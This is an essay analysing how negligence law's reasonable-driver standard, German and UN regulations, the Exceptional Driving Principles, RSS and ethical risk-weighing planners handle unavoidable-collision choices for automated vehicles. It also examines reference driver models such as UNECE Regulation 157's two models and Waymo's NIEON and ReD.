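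Most swerves would not raise this problem. A vehicle that enters another lane with a 5% chance of a crash isn't substantially certain to hit anyone, so a court would still judge the swerve by the standard of reasonable care.

### What Germany wrote into law

Germany has tried to settle some of these choices in advance. Its Ethics Commission proposed rules in 2017. The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 and a decree of 2022 adopted some of them. Kirchmair compares the commission's proposals with the act and the decree.

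| Choice | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Act of 2021 and decree of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People or property | People come first | Human life has the highest priority |
| People of different age, sex or health | No distinction | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| More people or fewer | No trading of one victim against another, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No explicit rule |
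| Occupants or people outside | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people | Protection of people outside must not rank below protection of occupants |

The last rule in the table was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain similar provisions on occupants and personal characteristics, and they also do not address the number of people at risk.

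Giving priority to human life is sensible if the choice is between hitting a person and hitting a wall, but it can lead to bad decisions when the risks are very unequal. Gurney imagines a vehicle that must choose between a 90% chance of causing $400,000 of property damage and a 0.00001% chance of severely injuring somebody. Software that always put people first might risk the property damage. With an injury valued at $5 million, it would accept an expected loss of $360,000 to avoid one of 50 cents. A workable rule would need a probability of injury below which the priority no longer applied, and the provisions Kirchmair describes don't include one.

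Kirchmair's main criticism is that the Act doesn't say whether vehicles should be programmed to minimise the number of victims, which leaves the decision to manufacturers. The commission itself disagreed on this question. Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled, in a case about hijacked aircraft, that the state can't sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. But some of the commission's reasoning suggested that minimising victims could be in everyone's interest, since nobody knows beforehand who will be in danger. Kirchmair argues that the state's duty to protect life may favour saving the larger group, particularly because a vehicle usually compares chances of harm and isn't programmed to kill anyone.

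He is right that silence leaves the decision to companies, but his case for protecting the larger group is weaker. The commission's argument depended on a program that lowered every road user's risk equally, and a rule favoring the larger group might not do that. Pedestrians and cyclists often travel alone, while cars can carry four or five people. A vehicle that always protected the larger group could shift danger from people in cars to people on foot, who are already easier to injure.

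Kirchmair also cites surveys in which most people wanted vehicles to save the greater number. Such surveys are an uncertain guide to what the law should be, because what people are told about the law affects their answers. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, gave groups of people different accounts of the law. Those told that the law required a driverless car to minimise casualties without favouritism were more likely to think the car was morally required to sacrifice its passenger.

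### How much of the choice the standard settles

Negligence law settles the easier choices between victims. A court could well find that a reasonable driver would swerve if swerving is far less dangerous than braking in lane, but swerving would be negligent if it is far more dangerous. The standard also rules out hitting a person to avoid minor vehicle damage, as it did for the driver who mounted the median in *Lake v. Holzer*.

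The reasonable-driver standard gives much less guidance when the risks are close. If one move carries a 30% chance of serious injury and the other 25%, a court would probably accept either, because reasonable care often allows more than one answer. The standard doesn't establish whether a smaller risk to two people outweighs a larger risk to one, or how much extra danger a passenger must accept for a stranger's sake. A company could choose different answers for two models of vehicle, and a jury might find both reasonable. A single answer for all vehicles would have to come from a legislature or a regulator, as it has in Germany on the question of weighing people's personal characteristics.

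The standard has more influence over how often these close choices come up. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and the same firm braking as in the earlier examples, a vehicle needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 5 metres from 15 mph. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, the faster vehicle can't stop in time and must endanger either her or the oncoming driver, while the slower one can stop in its lane before reaching her.

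## Turning the duty of care into driving software

A motion planner is the software that decides where a vehicle steers and when it brakes. It predicts what everyone nearby will do over roughly the next 10 seconds, generates possible paths and picks one. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two ways to build a legal or moral requirement into the planner. A constraint rules out every path that breaks the requirement, while a penalty makes the planner less likely to choose such a path but leaves it available.

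The difference between a constraint and a penalty matters when a pedestrian steps out and a car is coming the other way. A constraint could forbid the vehicle from going near the oncoming car, however much danger the pedestrian is in. With a penalty, the software could put the oncoming driver in some danger if doing so made the pedestrian sufficiently safer.

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) uses constraints derived from the duty of care. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford mechanical engineer, was part of the group and worked with collaborators at Ford. He explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the project began with Ford's policy of always following the law. The group wanted to know whether that policy applied to automated driving, and whether it could ever be ethical for a vehicle to break a traffic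 law.

### Driving as a social contract

The traffic code can't answer these questions alone, partly because it relies on phrases such as "reasonable and prudent". But D'Amato and colleagues point out that the law includes more than the code. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court said that a driver who prudently leaves the lane a little to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist commits no offence. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Jury instructions and the defence of necessity fill other gaps.

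D'Amato and colleagues treat this body of law as a social contract that sets out what road users owe one another. On this view, a driver who meets their legal duties has also met their ethical ones. Nobody has a further obligation to produce the best outcome for society, so a developer never has to decide whose death would be the smaller loss.

The principles apply in order of priority. Principle 0 requires the vehicle to keep a strict duty of care to each road user, and forbids it to breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Principle 1 lets it break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision, but only if no lawful manoeuvre would work, obeying the rule would do more harm, and breaking it would breach no duty to anyone else. Otherwise, Principle 2A requires the vehicle to obey every explicit rule, including speed limits that human drivers routinely exceed. Where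 a rule calls for judgement, Principle 2B lets the vehicle choose the action that keeps people moving, as long as the risk isn't unreasonable.

The lower principles distinguish good sense from bad habits fairly well. Principle 2A would have ruled out Tesla's rolling stop, because a stop sign is explicit. Principle 2B would let a vehicle pass a double-parked van where the code allows drivers to cross the line to avoid an obstruction. Strict obedience also helps legislators. If a city lowers a limit to 20 mph, every vehicle that follows these principles slows down, which the city can't expect of human drivers. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless should ask the regulator to change it.

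### Three envelopes

To turn the principles into engineering requirements, D'Amato and colleagues surround the vehicle with three nested zones, which they call envelopes. The largest is the ride comfort envelope. When another road user comes inside it, the vehicle may have to brake or steer sharply enough to bother its passengers. The duty of care envelope lies inside that one and marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty owed to another person. The collision envelope, the smallest, is the vehicle's outline plus a margin for sensor error. If the planner predicts that something will enter it, a collision is imminent.

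In ordinary traffic, the planner keeps everyone outside both the comfort envelope and the duty of care envelope. If it can't maintain both, it gives up the comfort envelope. If somebody comes inside the duty of care envelope but no collision is imminent, the vehicle restores the distance within a reasonable time while obeying every traffic rule. Once it predicts a collision, it takes the first physically possible option on an ordered list. In the table, the hazard is whoever or whatever the vehicle is about to hit.

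| Option | Collision with the hazard | Duty of care distance to the hazard | Duty of care distance to everyone else | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid | Keep | Keep | Obey |
| 2 | Avoid | Give up | Keep | Obey |
| 3 | Avoid | Give up | Keep | Break, but return to them or reach a safe state |
| 4 | Reduce with maximum braking and steering | Give up | Keep | Reach a safe state |

The vehicle never gives up its distance from other people. Option 3 must finish lawfully or safely because a planner looks only about 10 seconds ahead. Without this requirement, the vehicle might choose a path that only delayed a crash until after those 10 seconds.

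D'Amato and colleagues work through two versions of the pedestrian case on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. In both, a pedestrian suddenly enters the vehicle's lane, too close for it to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the vehicle uses option 3, crossing the line to pass her and then returning to its lane. If a car is coming, crossing would bring that car inside the duty of care envelope, so the vehicle uses option 4. It stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can, steers as far as the lane allows, and probably hits her.

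Gerdes defends this result by asking why it would be acceptable to steer into a law-abiding driver's car to avoid a bicycle. People who follow the rules should be able to travel without being drawn into somebody else's crash. He adds that too much about any collision is unknowable for software to determine that hitting the car would do less harm.

### How large should the envelope be?

Both outcomes depend on the size of the duty of care envelope. D'Amato and colleagues say it should reflect speed, weather, road surface, what the vehicle can physically do, and whether the other party is in a vehicle or on foot, but they give no figures. An older model provides a formula.

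Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presented Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They wanted an interpretation that matched how people understand the law, didn't make the vehicle so timid that it blocked traffic, and allowed engineers to prove that a vehicle complied. It formalises five rules:

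- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting people from behind, the minimum gap between two cars is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

where v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The rear car takes time t to respond, might accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that its planner has to expect from the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

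The proof that this works covers one dangerous episode at a time. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes too short, it starts braking within time t, at b or harder, and continues until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this, so the episode ends without a collision, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than B.

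Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, one behind the other. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during its response time and then brakes at 5 or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8. With a response time of one second, the minimum gap is about 27 metres. It would be 38 metres if the planner had to allow for the front car stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these figures, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. They also accept different figures for automated vehicles. A response time of 0.3 seconds reduces the minimum gap to 12.5 metres, so a developer could use the machine's quicker reactions to follow other cars more closely instead of more safely.

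D'Amato and colleagues say that the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the law requires because it is meant to guarantee against collisions. They warn that an oversized envelope could stop a vehicle from making an available evasive move. Gerdes points out that RSS doesn't explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, although a vehicle running it would still do something when one occurred.

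### A distant oncoming car

The principles are hardest to defend when swerving would put the oncoming driver at only slight risk. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 mph when a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it will hit her at about 32 mph and might well kill her. It could instead steer around her through the opposite lane, where a car is approaching at 50 mph from 130 metres away. If the manoeuvre takes two seconds, the two vehicles will still be about 40 metres apart when it ends, and the software estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision between them.

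RSS has a second formula, for cars travelling towards each other, which adds their stopping distances. If each car takes a second to respond, doesn't speed up in that time and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, they need about 116 metres between them. An envelope of 116 metres, or even 50, would keep the vehicle in its lane, while one of 30 metres would let it swerve and save her. The size of the envelope is therefore the most important number in the scheme, but the designers have not supplied it.

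Under negligence law, whether a driver breaches his duty to the oncoming motorist depends on all the circumstances, including the danger to the pedestrian, rather than on a fixed distance. Knutson swerved across a double yellow line, hit Myhaver's pickup and was still found not negligent. An automated vehicle following Principle 0 couldn't have made that swerve if it had detected the pickup in time. In this respect the principle is stricter than tort law, and D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that they interpret the duty strictly.

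They also depart from the defence of necessity. The Florida jury instruction they quote requires the harm avoided to outweigh the harm caused. They replace this comparison with a test of whether any collision occurs, however mild. Read literally, this test would stop a vehicle from scraping an empty car to save a pedestrian. In Goodall's imagined lawsuit, the vehicle that hit a drunken man instead of an empty driverless car would have done what the principles require. German law, by contrast, ranks human life above property.

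A rule that allows less risk to the oncoming driver also allows more risk to the pedestrian. Under the *Guyton* decision, which D'Amato and colleagues quote, ordinary care can include swerving. A jury could decide that a 1 in 1,000 risk to the oncoming driver was reasonable and that the vehicle was negligent for staying in its lane. The company might then lose because its vehicle obeyed Principle 0.

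The best argument for the strict rule is that the estimate of 1 in 1,000 could be badly wrong. Software that is overconfident about gaps in oncoming traffic would do a lot of damage, and an inspector can check a vehicle's distance much more easily than the accuracy of its probabilities. One could also make the envelope smaller when the pedestrian is in greater danger. This would bring the rule closer to negligence law, but it would again require weighing one person's risk against another's, which the principles were meant to avoid.

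### Planners that weigh the risks

Other engineers do this weighing openly. The simplest design, which the psychologist Joshua Greene has called a utilitarian car, would choose the path with the least total harm. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that also accounts for how fairly a path distributes the risk.

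For each possible path, the planner estimates the chance of hitting each road user and multiplies it by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm figure comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, with separate models for people inside and outside vehicles. It ignores property damage, age and gender. The planner then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. From the highest level that contains a path, it chooses the one with the lowest cost-function value.

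The risk part of that cost function combines four terms: the average risk to everybody, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and a term that reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger. When no valid path exists, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk.

The case of the distant oncoming car shows how these terms can conflict. Suppose braking gives a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian, with a harm of 0.4, so her risk is 0.36. Swerving creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a head-on crash, with a harm of 0.9 to both the passenger and the oncoming driver, so each has a risk of 0.0009. If we weight the terms equally and leave out responsibility, the costs are as follows.

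| Term | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| Inequality of risk | 0.24 | 0.0006 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The planner brakes, although braking exposes people to 200 times as much risk on average, because the term for the greatest harm leaves out probability. Halving that term's weight would give swerving the lower total. An exponent can also shrink the term, but Geisslinger and colleagues give no fixed value for it. The maximum acceptable risk could also change the result. If it were 0.01, only the swerve would be acceptable, and the planner would choose it without comparing totals. If it were 0.0005, neither path would be acceptable, and the planner would use the totals in the table and brake.

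Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum risk to a future social consensus, and suggest that countries or even individual users might want different values. Their planner therefore has the same gap as the duty of care envelope, but with more numbers left to set.

They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimised only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks that each planner produced. The risk to the vehicle was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical one produced much lower risks for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated crashes gave weaker support, since total harm to people outside the vehicle was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, perhaps because there were few crashes to compare.

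Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test because the other road users in the simulations followed fixed paths and didn't react to the vehicle. This term departs furthest from negligence law. A court may reduce a careless pedestrian's damages, but the driver still owes her reasonable care. The planner would reduce the care itself, although its designers keep her share of responsibility below 100% so that it always gives her some weight. They hope the term will discourage people from stepping out in front of vehicles they expect to stop, but it would do little to deter a child who doesn't know the software exists.

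According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that some of the planner's principles had been taken out of context and could directly conflict in certain scenarios. Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates every risk from the vehicle's point of view, although a cyclist in a driver's blind spot may know much more about the driver's movements than the driver knows about the cyclist's.

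Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that also estimates how uncertain other people are about what the vehicle will do next. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a version that assessed risk only from the vehicle's perspective, one that assessed it only from other people's, and one that averaged the two. Compared with the vehicle-only version, the averaged one lowered the measured risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22% and raised the vehicle's own by 7% to 9%. Considering only other people's perspective produced the highest total risk because it put the vehicle in too much danger.

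The averaged version wasn't always more cautious. In a merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its movements and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. This resembles what a considerate human driver does. But the researchers assigned the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers again didn't react to the vehicle. Other engineers reused the equality and greatest-harm terms to train a planner by trial and error in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). They note that a developer could add extra weight for pedestrians and cyclists, though someone would have to choose how much.

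### Why not just brake?

Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that a vehicle rarely needs any of these calculations, because hard braking in a straight line is nearly always the least risky response. She points out that a rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, and that braking and turning share its limited grip. A car that swerves must therefore either brake less, so that any collision happens at a higher speed, or risk a skid.

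A skidding car is hard for other people to avoid. It may also hit something sideways, which is much more dangerous for the people inside. Davnall cites British figures that put a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact at 3% from the front and 25% from the side. The software would also need to know whether the verge hides a ditch, whether somebody is standing behind a van, and which way a frightened pedestrian will jump. Braking requires none of this information, and other road users expect a car to brake.

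The strength of the argument depends on speed. Suppose a vehicle has to move 2 metres sideways to miss a pedestrian and can use all of its grip to do so, accelerating at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, including a 0.3-second reaction time, it needs about 14 metres to swerve and 17 to stop. Swerving therefore helps only if the pedestrian appears between about 14 and 17 metres away, where braking would reduce the impact speed to 14 mph or less. At 50 mph, the vehicle needs about 24 metres to swerve and 42 to stop, and if it only braked, it would hit a pedestrian 24 metres away at 36 mph.

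Davnall's conclusion is convincing on a city street but much less so on a fast, open road. She thinks sharp swerves at such speeds would be absurdly risky, and losing control at 50 mph is indeed worse than at 30. But the sideways force needed to move 2 metres in a given time doesn't increase with speed, and the vehicle in the case of the distant oncoming car would need only about 60% of its grip to get round the pedestrian.

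She claims to have proved it only for single-vehicle crashes. For more complicated cases she offers what she calls "incomplete justification". If a lorry is coming straight at the vehicle, for example, stopping in front of it may do little good. But an oncoming car usually strengthens the case for braking, because a swerve that goes wrong could cause a head-on collision.

In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025), who works on automated driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, also wants braking to be the default. He cites UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, which allows an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking for everyone involved, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the vehicle's predicted path, and doesn't force a driver in the next lane to brake harder than they can manage. A default with these exceptions is more flexible than always braking, and leaves room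 for vehicles such as the prototype Toyota Prius in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025), whose planner compares several evasive manoeuvres at once while allowing for uncertainty about what pedestrians and cyclists will do.

### Does the law already contain the ethics?

If the law has settled what drivers owe one another, developers may not need a separate ethical theory. D'Amato and colleagues cite the legal scholar Henry Prakken, who questioned whether automated vehicles need to treat ethical dilemmas specially. He argued that traffic law and ethics both aim at safety and efficiency, so their requirements almost completely coincide. Court decisions resolve many apparent conflicts, such as whether a driver may run a red light to get an injured person to hospital. Gerdes goes further and says existing law essentially solves the trolley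 problem for vehicles.

A related proposal, made in the title of a 2021 article by De Freitas and colleagues, is to replace driverless dilemmas with "more practical commonsense tests" of a vehicle's ethics. Such a test might check whether a vehicle slows down when a ball rolls into the street, which is a better guide to everyday driving than a choice between two victims. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the article when they concede that an algorithm can only receive limited information. It can't, for example, tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. But common sense doesn't supply weights or distances, and a vehicle that passes every such test must still respond in some way when a crash becomes unavoidable.

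One reply to Prakken and Gerdes is that the law has gaps. Kirchmair found that Germany's act doesn't settle whether to protect the larger group, and Goodall had earlier pointed to similar gaps in traffic law. A stronger reply is that the Exceptional Driving Principles rest partly on an ethical choice that the law didn't require. In American law, the test for a swerve is whether it was reasonable. D'Amato and colleagues replaced that test with a rule against endangering anyone new. They may have been right to do so, and they support the choice with philosophy, including the idea that individual rights take priority over the general good.

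They take that idea from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 article on the trolley problem, which only partly supports them. There she thought that a bystander may turn the trolley towards one person to save five. As Hölzer points out, she abandoned that view in 2008, which brought her closer to the position of D'Amato and colleagues.

Experts also disagree about how far vehicles should obey the law in ordinary driving. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from academia and six from industry. They showed each a video of an automated vehicle behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbade overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger would reach an important meeting on time if the vehicle kept up its speed. The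 experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. Suryana and colleagues would allow a vehicle to depart from the law when strict obedience would undermine other important values. Under Principle 2A, the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist until the lines ended, unless the local code treated the cyclist as an obstruction.

Gerdes said in January 2023 that Ford was using the principles to develop requirements for automated vehicles, and that he hoped other companies would adopt them as best practice. Prakken had suggested that industry standards could define what "reasonable" means for these vehicles. Either way, engineers would have to quantify how close to an oncoming car a competent driver would go to avoid hitting somebody, and no statute or court decision gives that figure.

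## Measuring a competent driver with computer models

Engineers can supply some of the missing numbers with a reference driver model, a computer model of how a chosen kind of human driver would respond to a traffic conflict. A conflict is a situation where two road users will probably collide unless somebody reacts. Engineers might simulate a car cutting in 20 metres ahead, let the model brake or steer, and record whether the cars collide and at what speed. They then run the automated vehicle's software through the same conflict and compare the outcomes.

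*Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) distinguishes models of a single driver from models of a whole population. A population model can estimate how many injuries a vehicle would prevent across many kinds of driver. A single-driver model is closer to the reasonable driver of negligence law and gives a pass or a fail, but someone must first decide how quickly that driver reacts, how hard they brake and what they treat as a warning.

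### The two drivers in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It forbids these systems to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but it doesn't quantify those terms, as de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) point out in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*.

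An annex from UNECE, the UN commission that issues the regulation, partly fills the gap. It treats a collision as preventable if a simulated competent and careful driver would avoid it. The annex covers three conflicts: another car cuts in, the car in front changes lane and reveals an obstacle, and the car in front brakes suddenly. It offers two models of the competent driver, which can brake but not steer.

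Model 1 uses fixed thresholds. When a car in the next lane starts to cut in, the modelled driver ignores it until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared after another 0.6 seconds. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding. The total delay before braking starts, 1.15 seconds, is close to the 1.2 seconds assumed for a human in earlier examples.

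Model 2 represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. The driver first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the driver's path before the driver has passed that car. If it would, the driver compares the gap between the cars with the distance needed to stop. The driver waits 0.75 seconds, then brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared for a developing risk and up to 6 for an imminent crash.

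Suppose the driver is doing 56 mph and a car 60 metres ahead in the next lane is doing 45 mph. If that car moves towards the driver's lane, Model 2 brakes gently, at about 1.7 metres per second squared. It would brake at 4 metres per second squared if the gap were under about 44 metres, and harder only if it were under about 7 metres.

The annex acknowledges that a vehicle may be able to prevent some collisions that no human could. But it uses the human models to set the conditions in which the vehicle must avoid a crash, so a vehicle that waited 1.15 seconds for no good reason might still pass this part of the test. A court that applied the superior-skill rule could hold the vehicle to a higher standard.

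### Checking the models against real drivers

UNECE put both models into the regulation before anyone had published a test of them in real emergencies. Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, had applied them only to ordinary motorway traffic. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested them on 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in.

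The near-crashes came from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on their usual journeys over two years. A search of its records found 685 suitable events, three of which were crashes. Researchers reviewed 209 of the events and dropped those in which the driver steered instead of braking, distraction contributed, the danger was slight or the video was poor.

For each of the remaining 38 events, Olleja and colleagues reconstructed the paths of both cars from the video and then removed the real driver's braking. That driver's car continued at a constant speed until the model applied the brakes. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

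Model 1 braked in 34 events. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across all 34, and it crashed in three. Model 2 braked in all 38 events and never crashed. It braked earlier than the real driver in 28, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and more than two seconds earlier in five. It once braked for a car two lanes away.

Both results follow from the formulas. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres between each side and the line. If the car moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, Model 1 starts braking when it is about 10 centimetres over the line. At 1.5 metres per second, the car is 1.25 metres over it before Model 1 brakes. A faster cut-in is more urgent, but the modelled driver doesn't react any sooner. In all three of Model 1's crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast.

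Model 2 has the opposite problem. In the example with the 60-metre gap, the driver would take about 14 seconds to pass the other car. If the other car is 1.5 metres to one side, a drift of only 11 centimetres per second would fail the first check, even though its driver may just be wandering slightly within the lane.

Olleja and colleagues think the real drivers were average or somewhat worse as a group, and two-thirds of them were under 35. This matters because the comparisons would mean little if the drivers had been unusually good. A competent and careful model should have braked earlier than these drivers did, but Model 1 usually braked later. The real drivers' record has no crashes partly because the study excluded crashes, but it excluded only three.

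A regulator using Model 1 could approve a vehicle that crashes where ordinary people don't. Model 2 could make the test too strict. If the modelled driver brakes at a meaningless drift and the other car cuts in a second later, the modelled driver has already slowed down, so the regulator may call the crash preventable when no human would have prevented it. The study covers only one kind of conflict, but it shows that neither model is ready to define a careful driver. Olleja and colleagues want the models to account for urgency, for example by considering how fast the other car is moving sideways.

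### When the clock starts

Waymo's NIEON model takes account of urgency. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict, meaning one who is sober, awake and looking at the road ahead. Waymo (2022) concedes that no such person exists, because everybody looks away sometimes. In this respect, NIEON closely resembles the courts' reasonable driver.

Researchers in a laboratory can measure reaction time from a clear signal, such as a brake light coming on, but traffic often provides no such signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes how Waymo instead measures reaction time from the moment events begin to contradict what the driver expected. The driver then responds once enough evidence of danger has accumulated.

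Suppose a driver responds after collecting one unit of evidence. A car that suddenly brakes hard might supply two units per second, so the driver responds in half a second. A car that slows gradually might supply half a unit per second, so the response takes two seconds. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a single reaction time describes real driving poorly. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, older methods predict responses that are too slow in sudden conflicts and too fast in gradual ones.

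The driver's expectations matter a great deal in this approach. A driver who has noticed children on the kerb should need less evidence before braking. If engineers model a driver who hasn't thought about the children, they give the automated vehicle extra time to brake that a court might not allow.

Waymo uses NIEON as a benchmark in scenario tests, including simulations. It takes the scenarios from its own driving records, police crash databases, dashcam footage and its experts' knowledge of where the vehicles operate. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues explain in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* that these tests cover urgent conflicts that other road users start. A vehicle could therefore do well in them and still cause conflicts of its own.

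### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, compares NIEON with Waymo's software. The researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler, Arizona, and put the software in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden move. They left out crashes in which another vehicle would have hit the Waymo from behind. The software entered 16 conflicts, and the researchers tested NIEON in the same ones.

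| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The NIEON model made five of its six remaining collisions less severe, but not the sixth. In every conflict, Waymo's software left a risk of serious injury no higher than the model's.

This is encouraging for Waymo, since an always-attentive human is a high standard. But the difference in collisions amounts to two conflicts, and all four researchers worked for Waymo, which built both the model and the vehicle. Waymo reported the same percentages in 2022, so they describe software that is several years old.

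### The speed the model inherits

NIEON takes over when the conflict begins, with the speed and position the automated vehicle has at that moment. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way so that it tests only collision avoidance (responding well once there is a conflict), separately from conflict avoidance (driving so that the conflict doesn't arise).

Suppose an automated vehicle is passing parked cars outside a school at 25 mph when a child steps out 8 metres ahead. The vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 7 metres per second squared and hits the child at about 17 mph. An attentive human driver who needs one second to react would not have started braking by then and would hit the child at 25 mph, about 8 mph faster than the automated vehicle did.

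A careful driver might have been going 15 mph on that street. With the same one-second reaction, that driver would hit the child at about 12 mph, 5 mph slower than the automated vehicle did. The vehicle can pass the test and still do worse than a careful human because the test assumes that NIEON approaches at the vehicle's speed, even if that speed is 35 mph.

This is a sensible way to keep the comparison fair in a test of braking and steering. It becomes misleading when someone uses the result to claim that a careful human would have done no better overall. That risk arises whenever a company cites such a model after a real crash, as Waymo did after a crash near a Santa Monica school in January 2026.

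Waymo has some evidence about conflict avoidance. In an earlier simulation of the Chandler crashes, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable ones without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing to let another car turn left. But that study compared the software with the drivers in the real fatal crashes, some of whom may have been drunk, drowsy or distracted. It didn't establish when a careful driver would have slowed down, or by how much.

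### A model that chooses what to do

In June 2026, *Nature Communications* published a more ambitious model, which Waymo calls ReD, for Reference Driver. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that people act to keep surprise low over time, and for a driver the surprises to avoid include crashes.

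NIEON concentrates on when a driver would react, and adds a separate model of the evasive manoeuvre. ReD simulates the whole response in a repeating cycle:

1. The modelled driver judges distance and speed from how large another vehicle looks and how quickly its image grows. Growth below a certain rate goes unnoticed.
2. The driver imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those in which it follows the rules.
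3. Surprise builds up as the current plan looks worse. Once it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.
4. The driver compares a limited number of plans and picks the one that best balances crash risk, safety margins, speed, lane position and the effort of braking or steering.

In one simulation, the simulated driver is following another car at 34 mph with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the car in front brakes hard. The driver takes 1.4 seconds to respond, with 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to change plans, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. In a tighter conflict, the driver notices sooner and may swerve as well. If the new plan doesn't work, the driver can change it.

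Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further tuning, on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction without giving way. Its median response times there were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the medians for people in a driving simulator. This result is the best evidence for the model, because a model can easily fit the data used to tune it.

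The model also reproduced human failures. Most people in the simulator crashed when the oncoming car headed straight for them at a shallow angle, apparently because they couldn't tell whether it would keep coming or turn back. The model crashed in 82% of runs. Having it evaluate ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%.

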